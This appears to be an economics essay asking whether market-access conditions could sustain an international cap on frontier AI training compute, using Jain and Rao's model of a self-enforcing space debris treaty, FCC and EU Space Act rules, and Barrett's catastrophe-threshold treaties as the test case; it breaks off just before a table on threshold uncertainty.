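# Can trade-access conditions sustain an international limit on frontier AI training? The self-enforcing debris treaty as a test case

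## Satellites, debris and AI training: the background

No outside authority can force states to keep a treaty, so economists have studied self-enforcing agreements, which each party prefers to keep given how the others would respond to a breach. Jain and Rao (2022), in *International cooperation and competition in orbit-use management*, modelled such an agreement for space debris and argued that market-access conditions for satellite services can help sustain it. These conditions are national requirements that a foreign supplier, or its home country, must meet before the supplier may sell in a country's market. An international limit on training advanced AI would also lack an enforcer, and the countries that might join it also buy AI services and chips from one another.

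### Orbit as a commons

Earth orbit is a commons, a resource that many parties use and none may close to the others. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 establishes this in law by allowing every state to explore and use outer space (Article I) and barring any state from claiming part of it as territory (Article II). Article VI requires each state to supervise the space activities of its own companies, which gives governments a legal basis for regulating satellites. Economists describe orbit as open access because anyone who can pay for a launch may put up a satellite, and no owner charges for the space it occupies.

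Open access leads to overuse. As an invented example, suppose a satellite costs 20 to build and launch, and earns 100 minus the number of satellites in orbit, because each addition raises the risk of collision for all of them. With 40 satellites in orbit, each earns 60 and makes a profit of 40, for a total profit of 1,600, the most the industry can make. But a forty-first satellite would still make a profit of 39, so another operator launches one. Others follow until there are 80 satellites, each earning only what it cost. This happens because each operator counts its own revenue and ignores how much its satellite reduces everyone else's. Jain and Rao's firms likewise keep launching until another satellite would bring no profit.

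Real orbits are filling quickly. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) counted about 40,000 tracked objects at the end of 2024, including about 11,000 active satellites. It also estimated that there were more than 1.2 million pieces of debris larger than one centimetre, which is big enough to wreck a spacecraft. Operators added over 4,000 satellites and other payloads during 2025 (ESA, 2026).

Unlike most pollution, orbital debris can create more of itself. In 1978 Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais predicted that random collisions would become an important source of small debris from about 2000, and that the debris would then keep multiplying even if launches added nothing to the total. This process is now called Kessler syndrome. Three decades later, Kessler, Johnson and colleagues revisited the prediction in *The Kessler Syndrome* and explained the mechanism. The number of collisions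 grows with the square of the number of objects, so doubling the objects quadruples the collisions, while explosions and other sources of debris increase only in proportion to the number of objects. At ten kilometres a second, a fragment can shatter a target 1,250 times its own mass. The impact produces 90 to 100 pieces that are each large enough to shatter another object as big as the target.

Only air drag counteracts this, and drag depends on altitude. Debris below about 650 kilometres comes down within days, months or years, while debris above 1,000 kilometres takes centuries or millennia, according to the OECD's *Informing government action on space debris mitigation*. Where collisions produce large fragments faster than drag removes them, the debris population grows even without new launches. In a model such as Jain and Rao's, that tipping point is the catastrophe threshold, the level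 of a harmful activity beyond which everyone suffers very large damage.

Kessler and colleagues expected the "catastrophe" to be slow. At the densities of 2010, they thought a significant change in small debris would take decades, though they warned that an ill-planned rush into low orbit could make it much quicker. The tracked population has more than doubled since then, partly because sensors have improved. In the full report behind its yearly summary, ESA (2026) still found that explosions and other break-ups produce more fragments than collisions do, so the cascade remains a projection. ESA also expects debris in low orbit to keep growing even if all launches stopped. If that is right, parts of low orbit are already past the threshold, and a treaty that only restrained launches would fail. Debris abatement therefore has to include removing old objects as well as producing fewer new ones.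 Yet debris costs little today. The OECD cites a NASA estimate of $58 million a year for American operators. Most of a treaty's benefits would come far in the future, and countries that refused to pay for the treaty would share in them.

### What a training limit would restrict

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training run sets these numbers. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and software measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce it. This repeats over trillions of fragments. In later stages the model attempts tasks, and the software adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Training takes thousands of specialised chips and weeks or months. A frontier run produces a model near the leading edge of its time. In its statistics, the research group Epoch AI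 counts a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest by compute when it came out.

Compute, the processing power used to train and run models, is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. There are two common ways to count it. The first multiplies the number of parameters in the model by the number of text fragments it is trained on, and then by six, a rule of thumb for the operations each parameter needs per fragment. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion fragments takes about 9 × 10^25 operations, not counting later stages of training. The second method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the running time. A hundred thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 per cent of that, perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations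 in a hundred days. An inspector could use the second method without seeing the model, but would need to know what the chips had been doing.

In mid-2026 Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch also estimated that the compute used to train frontier language models had grown roughly fivefold each year since 2020.

A training limit is an agreed cap on the compute used to train one AI model. Under a cap of 10^26, the hypothetical cluster above would have to stop its run after 29 days. Its owner could then use the chips to serve customers or train a different model, unless the agreement also prohibited that. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a cap of this sort, modeled on a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, and points out that it would not halt progress, because better data and algorithms would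 still improve models.

Recent figures suggest that this gap is wide. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a statement by the AI company Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used no more than 10^26 operations, including later training stages, and that many had used considerably less. The largest models could still have used more, as a reply to the post noted. Even so, a cap at 10^26 would not have constrained most of the models one leading company released that year. Negotiators who wanted the cap to bind would have to set it lower, and probably keep lowering it, and each reduction would give them more clusters to watch.

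The case for an international cap on training compute rests on dangers that no country can keep out alone. Finke lists several that governments might join an agreement to reduce, including engineered pandemics, the failure of military deterrence, and AI systems that act on their own and could at worst cause human extinction. Opponents such as McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that the United States would give up its lead, that checking compliance would require deeper access to models and data than anyone will grant, and that rivals would cheat and catch up. No such cap is in force as of December 2026.

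### Why breaking a limit can pay

Game theory has a standard way to model the opponents' worry about cheating. In the example below, two countries, A and B, have agreed to a limit. Each benefits when the other holds back, but would also gain some advantage by exceeding the limit itself. The payoffs are invented, with A's first in each cell.

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
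| **A breaks it** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by breaking it. If B breaks it, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. A does better by breaking the limit in both cases, and because the table is symmetrical, the same is true of B. So both break the limit and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual breach is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Better information would not help, because A would break the limit even if it were certain that B was keeping it.

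Within a country, a court solves the problem by fining whoever breaks the contract. States have nothing comparable. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, and those members include the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. States can also leave a treaty lawfully. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets a party withdraw if it cites extraordinary events. Finke concludes that great powers in an AI agreement would feel only minor material pressure to comply and would do so mainly to protect their reputation.

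Unenforced rules on space debris have had some effect, but too little. The main international guidelines date from 2002 and are not binding; each nation decides how to apply them. They recommend that operators clear low orbit within 25 years of a mission's end. ESA found that only 57 per cent of satellites heavier than a tonne whose missions had ended since 2020 were on course to do so. Smaller satellites did far better, but largely because they fly so low that drag removes them anyway.

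Without a court, the parties can try to impose the fine themselves. Suppose a country that keeps the limit stops trading with one that breaks it, and this trade penalty lowers the breaker's payoff by 2. If we ignore for now the loss to the country imposing the penalty, it changes only the two cells where one country keeps the limit and the other breaks it.

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
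| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A breaks it** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by keeping the limit if B keeps it (a payoff of 3 rather than 2) and by breaking it if B breaks it (1 rather than 0). The dilemma has become a coordination game with two Nash equilibria, mutual compliance and mutual breach. Which one the countries reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these payoffs, A should comply if it thinks B is more likely than not to comply.

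The penalty has to be more than 1, the amount a party gains by breaking the limit alone, or the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. It also has to be likely. If A saw only a 40 per cent chance that B would notice a breach, the expected penalty would be 0.8, and breaking the limit would be worth 3.2 to A, against 3 for keeping it.

### From orbit to compute

Jain and Rao claim that market-access conditions make it costlier for a country to leave a debris treaty and free-ride on the countries that remain. Could conditions on access to AI markets, and to the chips that training requires, do the same for a training limit? Compute is said to be more concentrated than orbital capacity, harder to observe and easier to move, all of which would affect the answer.

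Concentration ought to help sustain a limit, because a few suppliers or host countries could withhold what everyone else needs. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Compute is less concentrated by company. Epoch AI estimated that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Orbit is also unevenly shared. SpaceX alone had 4,762 Starlink satellites in orbit in early 2024, according to the OECD.

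Poor visibility would weaken enforcement, since nobody can punish a breach that nobody has noticed. Radar and telescopes on the ground track satellites, although ESA reports a growing number of fragments that no one can trace to a source. Training runs are harder to observe because they happen indoors. Epoch AI had so little information from the developers of several Chinese models that it inferred the training compute from the models' performance, which is possible only after a model is released.

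A satellite company can already escape a strict regulator by operating from a more lenient country, even though its satellites stay in the same crowded orbits. There are more ways to escape a limit on compute. Owners can ship chips across a border or rent them to a customer abroad, and Epoch AI suggests that developers may come to split one run across more clusters. New sites can also be built quickly. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre that Finke cites took around four months, which may be less time than governments would need to agree that a breach had occurred and cut off trade.

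## How conditions on market access limit a satellite fleet

Although no country may close orbit to a foreign company, every country can decide who sells satellite services to its own residents. Jain and Rao build the first half of their model on that power. Their market-access conditions include radio licences, design standards, taxes on debris and anything else that makes a market costly to enter. They treat each condition as bilateral, which here means that one country sets it for all suppliers under another country's jurisdiction, not that the two countries sign a treaty.

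### From zero profit to fleet size

The model describes the long run. Firms in each spacefaring country operate a fleet of identical satellites, and one satellite can serve customers in several countries. Country j pays a fixed price, p_j, for the service of one working satellite. The price is fixed because customers could switch to cable or another ground-based service.

A number between 0 and 1, written τ_ij (tau), represents the conditions that country j imposes on fleet i. At 0 the fleet sells freely in that country's market, and at 1 it cannot sell there at all. At 0.4 the fleet loses 40 per cent of what it would have earned there. Jain and Rao call this a tax but assume that it raises no money, so the lost 40 per cent is service that nobody receives.

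A working satellite in fleet i therefore earns R_i, the sum over all markets of p_j(1 − τ_ij). A fleet of S_i satellites costs m_i × S_i² to launch and maintain, so the average cost per satellite is m_i × S_i, which rises as the fleet grows because firms in the same country compete for launches and skilled staff.

Debris destroys some of the satellites. Each satellite produces d pieces over its life, earlier activity left D0 pieces of legacy debris, and countries remove or prevent Q pieces. With S satellites across all fleets, the total number of pieces is D = dS + D0 − Q. Each piece has a probability k of destroying any given satellite, so the share that survives to provide service is s = 1 − kD.

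Firms keep launching until profit is zero, which happens when average revenue, s × R_i, equals average cost, m_i × S_i. Rearranging gives S_i = a_i × s, where a_i = R_i/m_i is the fleet that firms would launch if debris never destroyed anything. If A is the sum of the a_i, the total number of satellites is A × s. But s itself depends on that total, because more satellites leave more debris: s = 1 − k(dAs + D0 − Q). Solving for s gives

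s = (1 − kD0 + kQ) / (1 + kdA).

Jain and Rao obtain the same fleet sizes by inverting a matrix, but this form makes it easier to see what each quantity does.

An invented example has two countries, two fleets and two markets of equal size, with k = 0.00001, d = 10, D0 = 10,000, Q = 0, and a = 15,000 for each fleet. Then kdA = 3, and s = 0.9/4 = 0.225. Firms launch 15,000 × 0.225 = 3,375 satellites for each fleet, or 6,750 in total, and about 1,519 of these survive to provide service. Real losses are far smaller, but high losses make the effects easier to follow.

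### Why the other fleet grows

If country 1 now imposes a charge of 0.4 on fleet 2, the fleet keeps all its revenue in country 2 but only 60 per cent of its revenue in country 1. Its value of a therefore falls by a fifth, to 12,000. A falls to 27,000, and the surviving share rises to 0.9/3.7, or about 0.243. Fleet 2 shrinks from 3,375 satellites to about 2,919.

Fleet 1 faces no charge, and the cleaner orbit makes it worth launching more satellites, so it grows by 274 to about 3,649. This offsets 60 per cent of fleet 2's loss of 456. The offset is called the rebound, the part of one supplier's cutback that others offset by expanding. The total number of satellites still falls by 182, and debris falls by 2.4 per cent, from 77,500 pieces to about 75,676.

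Under Jain and Rao's Proposition 1, a charge in general shrinks the fleet it applies to and enlarges the others by less. The solved form gives the same result for any number of fleets. The rebound equals kdB/(1 + kdB), where B is the sum of the a_i for all the other fleets, and is always below 1. In the example, kdB is 1.5 and the rebound is 60 per cent. With nine other fleets of the same size, kdB would be 13.5 and the rebound 93 per cent. A condition on one fleet among many therefore achieves little unless the importing country also applies it to the others.

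Some of the rebound may come from the same companies moving to the country whose satellites face lighter conditions. Jain and Rao accept either this reading or one in which firms already there expand.

Removing debris also causes a rebound, because a cleaner orbit attracts more launches. Under Proposition 2, every fleet grows when countries remove debris, and fleets that face lower charges grow more. In the example, if governments removed 4,000 pieces, firms would launch another 300 satellites, which would produce 3,000 pieces, so total debris would fall by only 1,000. Under Proposition 3, removal still reduces debris on balance. In the solved form, each piece removed lowers the total by 1/(1 + kdA) of a piece, which is a quarter of a piece in the example.

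These three results require fewer assumptions than Jain and Rao make in their proofs. They assume that no country's satellite business is so profitable that it crowds all the others out of orbit, and they cite the American company Planet and the Finnish company ICEYE as evidence that several countries operate fleets. In their model, this is always true if satellites cost something to launch. For Proposition 3 they also assume that kd is less than one half, but the result follows from the solved form without this assumption. Their formula for two fleets has the wrong denominator, but the proofs that follow use the right one.

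### Whether a country would choose to impose a charge

The charge's effect on the number of satellites matters only if some country wants to impose it. Jain and Rao measure a country's benefit as the market value of the service its residents receive from surviving satellites. In the example, each country starts with the service of about 1,519 satellites. After country 1 imposes its charge, it receives the equivalent of about 1,314, a loss of 13.5 per cent. Country 1 loses service even though more satellites survive, because fleet 2 now delivers only 60 per cent of its service to country 1.

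Country 1 has paid to clean up orbit, but the gain goes to Country 2, whose fleet it charged. Country 2 still receives everything that both fleets can deliver, and the orbit is cleaner, so its benefit rises by about 5 per cent. Its satellite firms made no profit before the charge and still make none.

Jain and Rao's Proposition 4 suggests the opposite. With enough legacy debris, they argue, there is a "global regulatory equilibrium" in which every country chooses to charge every fleet, including its own. This matters to their wider argument because self-interest would then lead governments to adopt the conditions that support a debris treaty before anyone had negotiated it.

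They weigh the service a country loses against two gains, a cleaner orbit and a larger domestic fleet. In the example, a charge of just 0.01 directly deprives country 1 of the service of 7.6 working satellites, and of another 2.4 because fleet 2 shrinks. Country 1 gains 1.4 from the growth of fleet 1 and 2.8 from better satellite survival, leaving a net loss of 5.7.

Could more legacy debris reverse that? Let F be the rate at which the total fleet falls as the charge rises from zero. Survival improves by kdF, and this helps all S satellites, so the gain is kdF × S. The loss is s(S_i + F), which covers both the service that the charge destroys and the fall in the number of satellites. A small charge pays if

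kdF × S > s(S_i + F).

In their Assumption 3, Jain and Rao divide both sides of this condition by S and write the fall as a fraction of the total fleet, f = F/S. The left side should then be kdf × S, but the version of the paper dated 10 September 2022 gives only kdf. The units don't match, because kdf is a number per satellite and the right side is a pure number. As a result, whether the condition holds depends on whether one counts satellites singly or in thousands.

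The missing factor changes the result. In the printed condition, heavy legacy debris makes s very small, which shrinks the right side and leaves the left side alone. With the factor restored, both sides shrink together, because old debris destroys the same share of the satellites on each side. Legacy debris cancels out, leaving

w(kdA − 1) > 1 + kdA,

where w is the share of the fleet's revenue that comes from the country imposing the charge. Since w cannot exceed 1, the left side can never be larger than kdA − 1, and the condition always fails. A small charge that destroys service and raises no revenue always costs the country that sets it, whatever other countries charge. The printed condition, with satellites counted singly, can hold only when the total fleet is smaller than one satellite.

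Jain and Rao also use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but it does not establish the proposition. The theorem could show at most that some equilibrium exists, and the example has an equilibrium in which neither country charges anything.

There are exceptions for large charges. In a very crowded orbit with two equal fleets, a country that supplies more than about 59 per cent of one fleet's revenue can gain by banning that fleet completely. Few countries are likely to supply that much of a worldwide satellite business's revenue.

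A charge can also benefit a country that keeps the revenue, as it would with an ordinary tax. Country 1 then has the service of about 1,314 satellites plus revenue worth the service of another 284, so its total benefit is about 5 per cent higher than before the charge. The general condition for a gain is that kdA exceeds 1, which means that debris from active fleets destroys more than half the satellites that legacy debris would have spared. If both countries charged each other's fleets at 0.4 and kept the money, each would gain about 11 per cent. But orbit today is far less crowded than that. NASA's estimate of the cost to American operators suggests that debris still reduces satellites' earnings by only a small fraction.

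Two features of the model make charges look worse than they may be. It values service at its full price without subtracting what customers pay, so a country whose residents could switch to cable at a similar price would lose less than the model counts. In this half of the model, governments also ignore the damage from crossing the catastrophe threshold. If the threshold lay between 75,676 and 77,500 pieces in the example, country 1's charge would avert the catastrophe, and a government that counted the damage might willingly accept the loss of service. That motive differs from the one behind Proposition 4, but Jain and Rao need something like it to support their advice to start with national rules when there is a lot of legacy debris.

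### Rules that make satellites cleaner

The model's charge works only by making satellites less profitable. Most real debris rules also change the satellite itself. An operator may have to carry fuel for a final descent, drain tanks and batteries that could explode, or fly lower, where drag clears wreckage sooner. In the model, such a rule would both impose a cost and lower d, the debris per satellite.

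To extend the model, let each fleet have its own d and replace kdA with k(d_1a_1 + d_2a_2). Suppose country 1's condition costs fleet 2 the same as before, including the 40 per cent of service that country 1 loses, but halves the debris from each of fleet 2's satellites.

| | No charge | Charge of 0.4 on fleet 2 | Same charge, and fleet 2's debris per satellite halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites in fleet 1 | 3,375 | 3,649 | 4,355 |
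| Satellites in fleet 2 | 3,375 | 2,919 | 3,484 |
| Pieces of debris | 77,500 | 75,676 | 70,968 |
| Surviving share | 22.5% | 24.3% | 29.0% |
| Country 1's benefit, in working satellites | 1,519 | 1,314 | 1,871 |

Country 1 now gains 23 per cent instead of losing 13.5 per cent. It would break even if the rule cut fleet 2's debris per satellite by about 22 per cent. The rebound is larger than before, and there are more satellites than without any rule. Debris still falls by 8.4 per cent because half the satellites are cleaner.

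One importing country can have this effect because operators use the same satellite in several markets. If country 1 requires fuel for disposal, the satellite carries that fuel over country 2 as well. A firm will comply as long as doing so costs less than giving up country 1's customers, so only a country with a large market can impose expensive rules. The orbit also needs to be crowded. Where debris destroys few satellites, cleaner satellites prevent few losses, and the importing country may not recover its costs.

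### Why satellite service is hard to resell

A country gains little by banning a supplier from its market if the supplier can still sell there through a third country. Jain and Rao observe that customers typically cannot resell satellite services in this way, which gives the importing country leverage that it lacks over most other resources. A fishing boat, by contrast, can register under a lenient flag, ignore another country's rules and sell its catch at the world price.

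A household with satellite broadband needs a dish on its own roof that exchanges radio signals with satellites overhead. Nobody can buy the connection in one country and ship it to another, so the household's government can block it by refusing to license the frequencies or by banning the equipment. This control is imperfect, and people in Iran have used smuggled Starlink terminals. But smuggling is a poor way to serve a mass market, and a company that wants to sign up ordinary subscribers, advertise and take local payments needs the government's consent.

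Satellite images are easier to pass on. An image is a file, so like the output of an AI model, it can reach a customer through an intermediary who removes any trace of the supplier. A government that wants to control imagery therefore has to regulate intermediaries too. The draft EU Space Act would partly do this. According to The Journal of Space Commerce, the text that circulated among EU governments in May 2026 would place obligations on companies that distribute satellite data in the EU, and on foreign launch companies and satellite operators.

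### American conditions on foreign satellites

The United States has attached debris conditions to market access for two decades. Its Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the radio frequencies that American satellites use and decides whether foreign-licensed satellites may serve American customers. A 2004 FCC order required foreign-licensed operators seeking access either to describe how they would limit debris, as American applicants had to, or to show that their home regulator directly and effectively supervised their debris plans.

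The alternative comes close to a bilateral condition, because a company's access can depend on how well its home country regulates. It also gives that country a reason to improve its rules, since its companies don't need a separate American review if it supervises them well.

In September 2022 the FCC began requiring satellites that end their missions in low orbit, or pass through it, to leave as soon as practicable and within five years, rather than the 25 years in the international guidelines. After a two-year transition, the rule applied to foreign-licensed satellites seeking American customers as well as to American ones. A dead satellite left in orbit for the full five years would be there a fifth as long as one left for the full 25. If the debris around it stayed equally dense, its chance of a collision during that period would fall by about four-fifths.

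Rules like this do well in the extended model because they reduce the debris a satellite is likely to cause and also apply to foreign fleets. This rule's legal basis was less secure, and leaders of the House science committee questioned at the time whether Congress had given a communications regulator this kind of authority over debris.

The FCC's record shows that a large importing country is willing to impose such conditions without a treaty, which is part of what Proposition 4 predicts. But the motive may not have been the one in the model. American companies own much of what is in orbit, and a regulator that binds them has an obvious reason to bind their foreign competitors too.

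### The EU Space Act

The European Commission proposed the EU Space Act on 25 June 2025 (Gleiss Lutz, *EU Space Act Update*). The Act would set common rules on safety, resilience and sustainability for satellite operators. Under the original proposal, most of it would apply from 2030, and foreign operators would have to register with the EU and meet its requirements before serving European customers.

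Operators from some countries would have an easier route. The Commission could issue an equivalence decision, which accepts another country's rules as comparable to the EU's and lets that country's operators into the market on that basis. This fits Jain and Rao's definition of a bilateral condition almost exactly, because the decision concerns a country and covers all the operators under its jurisdiction.

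The Act is not yet law. Ministers supported its general aims in December 2025 but asked for simpler rules, according to the European Parliament's page *EU space law*. Cyprus, which chaired the meetings of EU governments in the first half of 2026, then drafted a compromise text, published as the Council of the EU's *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (2026). Every member state entered a scrutiny reservation, a formal notice that it had not finished examining the text. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026) reported that all of them kept their reservations throughout Cyprus's term as chair.

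In November 2026 the European Parliament's industry committee adopted its own position by 72 votes to one, with two abstentions, and backed opening negotiations with the member states. The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026) describes two changes that would make market access harder to get and keep. Equivalence decisions would last four years, renewable once for a year, and a country would qualify only if it gave EU operators access to its market in return.

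The time limit would suit the leverage Jain and Rao have in mind, because a country that relaxed its debris rules would soon face another decision. The demand for reciprocal access serves a different purpose, since a country with excellent debris rules could fail the test by protecting its own satellite companies. Its operators would then face extra costs that did nothing to reduce debris. The Act's rules on cybersecurity and light pollution may be worthwhile for other reasons, but for debris they resemble the plain charge, which raises costs without making satellites cleaner.

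American objections focus on the conditions for foreign companies. In late November 2026, US officials challenged the draft's proposed reciprocity requirements and its extraterritorial rules, under which European law would affect how American companies build and run satellites outside Europe, as Faleti (2026) reported in *US Sends Team to Challenge Proposed EU Space Act Over Extraterritorial Reach*. The extraterritorial rules also allow one market to help clean up an orbit everyone shares, so the EU could not drop them without losing most of the effect on foreign debris.

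*The EU Space Act Could Cost the U.S. Billions* (2026), from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, an American trade group, proposes a negotiated equivalence decision to reduce the costs to the United States. One obstacle is that several American agencies share the regulation of space, and none could grant the EU recognition in return on its own.

In a separate dispute over satellite access, the US ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, warned in October 2026 of “devastating” consequences for European companies if Brussels restricted American competitors in parts of its market, according to Meduza's *US threatens Europe with ‘devastating’ retaliation if EU restricts SpaceX’s access* (2026). Jain and Rao's model does not allow for such a threat, because its countries can respond only with charges on satellites. In the example, if country 2 answered country 1's charge with 0.4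 on fleet 1, its own benefit would drop from 5 per cent above the starting level to 11 per cent below, while country 1 would end up slightly better off because orbit would be cleaner still. A government that can retaliate against cars or software instead does not face that deterrent.

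## What makes the debris treaty enforce itself

Charges on satellites can reduce debris, but they don't guarantee it will stay below the catastrophe threshold. Jain and Rao therefore add a treaty under which each country agrees to remove some debris or avoid producing it. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, devised this kind of treaty for greenhouse gases and named space debris as another possible use.

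### How leaving makes a country worse off

In both models, only total abatement matters, not who supplies it. If the total is too small to stay below the threshold, every country loses X. A country's costs rise faster than its abatement, because it does the easiest work first.

Suppose five countries together need 100 units of abatement, and supplying q units costs a country q²/2. If they share the work equally, each supplies 20 units at a cost of 200. Let X, the loss to each country if the total falls short, be 800. A country that stopped contributing would save 200 but lose 800, so none wants to stop. If nobody is contributing, no country wants to start either, because it would have to supply all 100 units itself, at a cost of 5,000, to avoid losing 800. Both outcomes are therefore stable, as in Jain and Rao's Proposition 5, and a treaty helps countries settle on the better one.

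The treaty must also deal with a country that leaves and hopes the others will do its share. Under Proposition 6, the remaining members respond by doing less. They cut their abatement until the gap is as large as the leaver would still rather fill than let the catastrophe happen. With X at 800, that gap is 40 units, which would cost the leaver 800. The other four supply the remaining 60 units, or 15 each, and their costs fall from 200 to 112.5. The leaver's costs have quadrupled, so it would have done better to stay. (At exactly 40 units it is indifferent between filling the gap and suffering the catastrophe, so in practice the members would leave it slightly less to do.)

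Now let X be 150. A leaver would fill a gap of at most about 17 units, because an eighteenth would bring its costs above 150. That is less than the 20 units it provides inside the treaty, so leaving would reduce its burden and the treaty fails. Little is lost, since each country would have been paying 200 to avoid a loss of 150. Barrett shows that when abatement has no benefit except avoiding the catastrophe, the treaty works whenever avoiding it is worth the cost.

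Fear of the catastrophe holds this treaty together. In both versions of the treaty, the members don't fine a country that leaves, close their markets to it or impose any other trade penalty. Market-access conditions are in place before anyone leaves, and in the model they stay the same afterwards.

The punishment also depends on who commits first. Suppose the leaver closes its debris programme and convinces the others that it will never reopen it. Each of the other four can then supply 25 units at a cost of 312.5, or lose 800. They would supply the units, and the leaver would get a clean orbit without contributing. Barrett rules this out by assuming that treaty members commit to their abatement before the leaver chooses its own. The justification is the custom that states keep the treaties they have joined, which Barrett acknowledges is enforced outside the model, so even this self-enforcing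 treaty needs some outside help. Slow-growing debris makes the commitment harder to believe, because members that had cut back their abatement would have years to change their minds.

### What market-access conditions add

In Jain and Rao's Proposition 7, charges on satellites make the treaty easier to sustain. One reason is that charges shrink fleets, which leaves less debris to remove. The effect can be large. In the earlier example with two fleets, there were 77,500 pieces of debris before any charge. If the catastrophe threshold is 70,000, countries would have to remove 30,000 pieces to lower the total by 7,500, because new launches offset three-quarters of any removal.

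Country 1's charge of 0.4 on fleet 2 cuts the required abatement by 30 per cent, to 21,000, although the charge by itself reduced debris by only 2.4 per cent. The required abatement falls this much because the starting point is closer to the threshold and because removal now attracts fewer new satellites.

A cut of that size could make the failed treaty work. If the five countries needed 70 units instead of 100, each would supply 14 at a cost of 98. With X at 150, a country that left would still fill a gap of 17 units, more than the 14 it would supply as a member, so it would no longer gain by leaving.

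Jain and Rao treat X as the same for every country, whatever charges its fleet faces. But a country whose satellite companies have lost foreign customers may have less to lose if orbit becomes unusable. In this example, the charge cuts the cost of staying in the treaty by about half, so it still helps unless it cuts the country's loss from a catastrophe by more than half.

### An error in the benefit term

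The second argument for Proposition 7 is weaker. Debris abatement has some value even if no catastrophe is near, because fewer satellites are destroyed. But Jain and Rao calculate the marginal benefit, which is what a country gains from one more unit of abatement, and use it in the country's payoff where the total benefit of all the abatement belongs.

This reverses the effect. In their formula the marginal benefit falls as abatement increases, so the payoff falls too, as if a cleaner orbit made the country worse off. In Lemma 4 they find that charges weaken this effect, and they count this as a second way in which charges support the treaty. But the harm that charges reduce arises only because the formula uses the wrong quantity.

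Barrett uses total benefit and gets the opposite result. If each unit of abatement is worth 3 to every country, a country would supply 3 units in its own interest. With X at 150, a country that left the treaty would fill a gap of about 20.3 units instead of 17.3. This is slightly more than its treaty share of 20, so the treaty holds. If 3 is instead the rate at which marginal benefit falls in Jain and Rao's version, the country that left would fill only 14.6 units.

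The falling marginal benefit of abatement is a mistake. One can reproduce the formula by taking the revenue of a country's own fleet and counting only the debris that fleet creates, leaving out old debris, other fleets' debris and the pieces removed. In the full model, abatement increases both the number of satellites and the share that survive. Their service is the product of the two, so each additional unit of abatement is worth more than the last.

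With the correct benefit, charges have a drawback that Proposition 7 omits, because they reduce what a country gets from satellites and therefore what it gains from protecting them. In the example, with debris held at 70,000 pieces, the charge on fleet 2 reduces the value of removing one more piece by about 3 per cent for country 2's residents and 20 per cent for country 1's. If country 2's government cares about its satellite companies' revenue instead of its residents' benefit, the reduction for country 2 is 31 per cent.

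If the value of each unit of abatement is constant, as in Barrett's model, a charge therefore strengthens the treaty when it reduces a country's required abatement by more units than it reduces the amount the country would do anyway. With a threshold of 70,000, the charge does this in almost every case. But with a threshold of 50,000, the same charge cuts the required abatement by only 14 per cent. A government that cared mainly about its companies' revenue, and would have done nearly half its share anyway, would then become less willing to stay in the treaty.

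### When only some countries join

Other work on debris treaties has found that many countries stay out. *An International Environmental Agreement for Space Debris Mitigation Among Asymmetric Nations* (Singer 2012), a thesis reprinting a paper written with John Musacchio, models one measure, removing satellites from orbits between 900 and 1,000 kilometres when their missions end. It assumes that removing a satellite prevents damage worth about $1 million today and costs half as much on average. But the country that pays receives only part of the benefit, so it removes too few satellites.

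Countries can form a coalition in which some members pay others to remove more debris. A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Singer searched every possible coalition, using launch shares based on real satellite ownership.

| | Seven countries | Fifteen countries |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the best stable coalition | 4 | 5 |
| Satellites removed per year without a treaty | 0.82 | 0.62 |
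| With the best stable coalition | 2.23 | 1.49 |
| With every country cooperating | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Share of the possible improvement achieved | 65% | 37% |

The biggest launchers joined because they had the most to gain, and in the seven-country case two of them paid two smaller countries to remove more satellites. This was possible because the countries were unequal. With fifteen identical countries, the best coalition had two members and achieved about 1.5 per cent of the possible improvement.

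Jain and Rao note that Singer and Musacchio left out open access, and ask whether including it would allow full participation. But the more important difference is that Singer and Musacchio's model has no catastrophe threshold. Each abandoned satellite adds a little damage, so a country that leaves the treaty loses only a little. Barrett's model gives a similar result when there is no realistic prospect of avoiding the catastrophe. Only three countries sign, no matter how many there are, and they abate little more than they would have without a treaty. When X is large enough and the threshold is known, all countries sign, even though the model has no open access.

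Singer suggests negotiating separate treaties for different layers of orbit, each among the few countries that use that layer heavily. This works better for debris than for greenhouse gases, which spread through the whole atmosphere.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

The treaty's punishment works because a small shortfall brings the whole loss. If 100 units are needed and countries supply 99, every country loses X. But if countries know only that the threshold lies within a range, supplying one unit less makes the catastrophe just slightly more likely. The country that cuts back keeps all of the saving, which is certain, and shares the added risk with every other country.

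The table shows how the outcome in the five-country example changes as the range widens. It assumes that X is 800, every point in the range is equally likely, and all countries supply the same amount. The third column gives the best outcome that no country would want to depart from alone. Losses include the cost of abatement and the expected damage.

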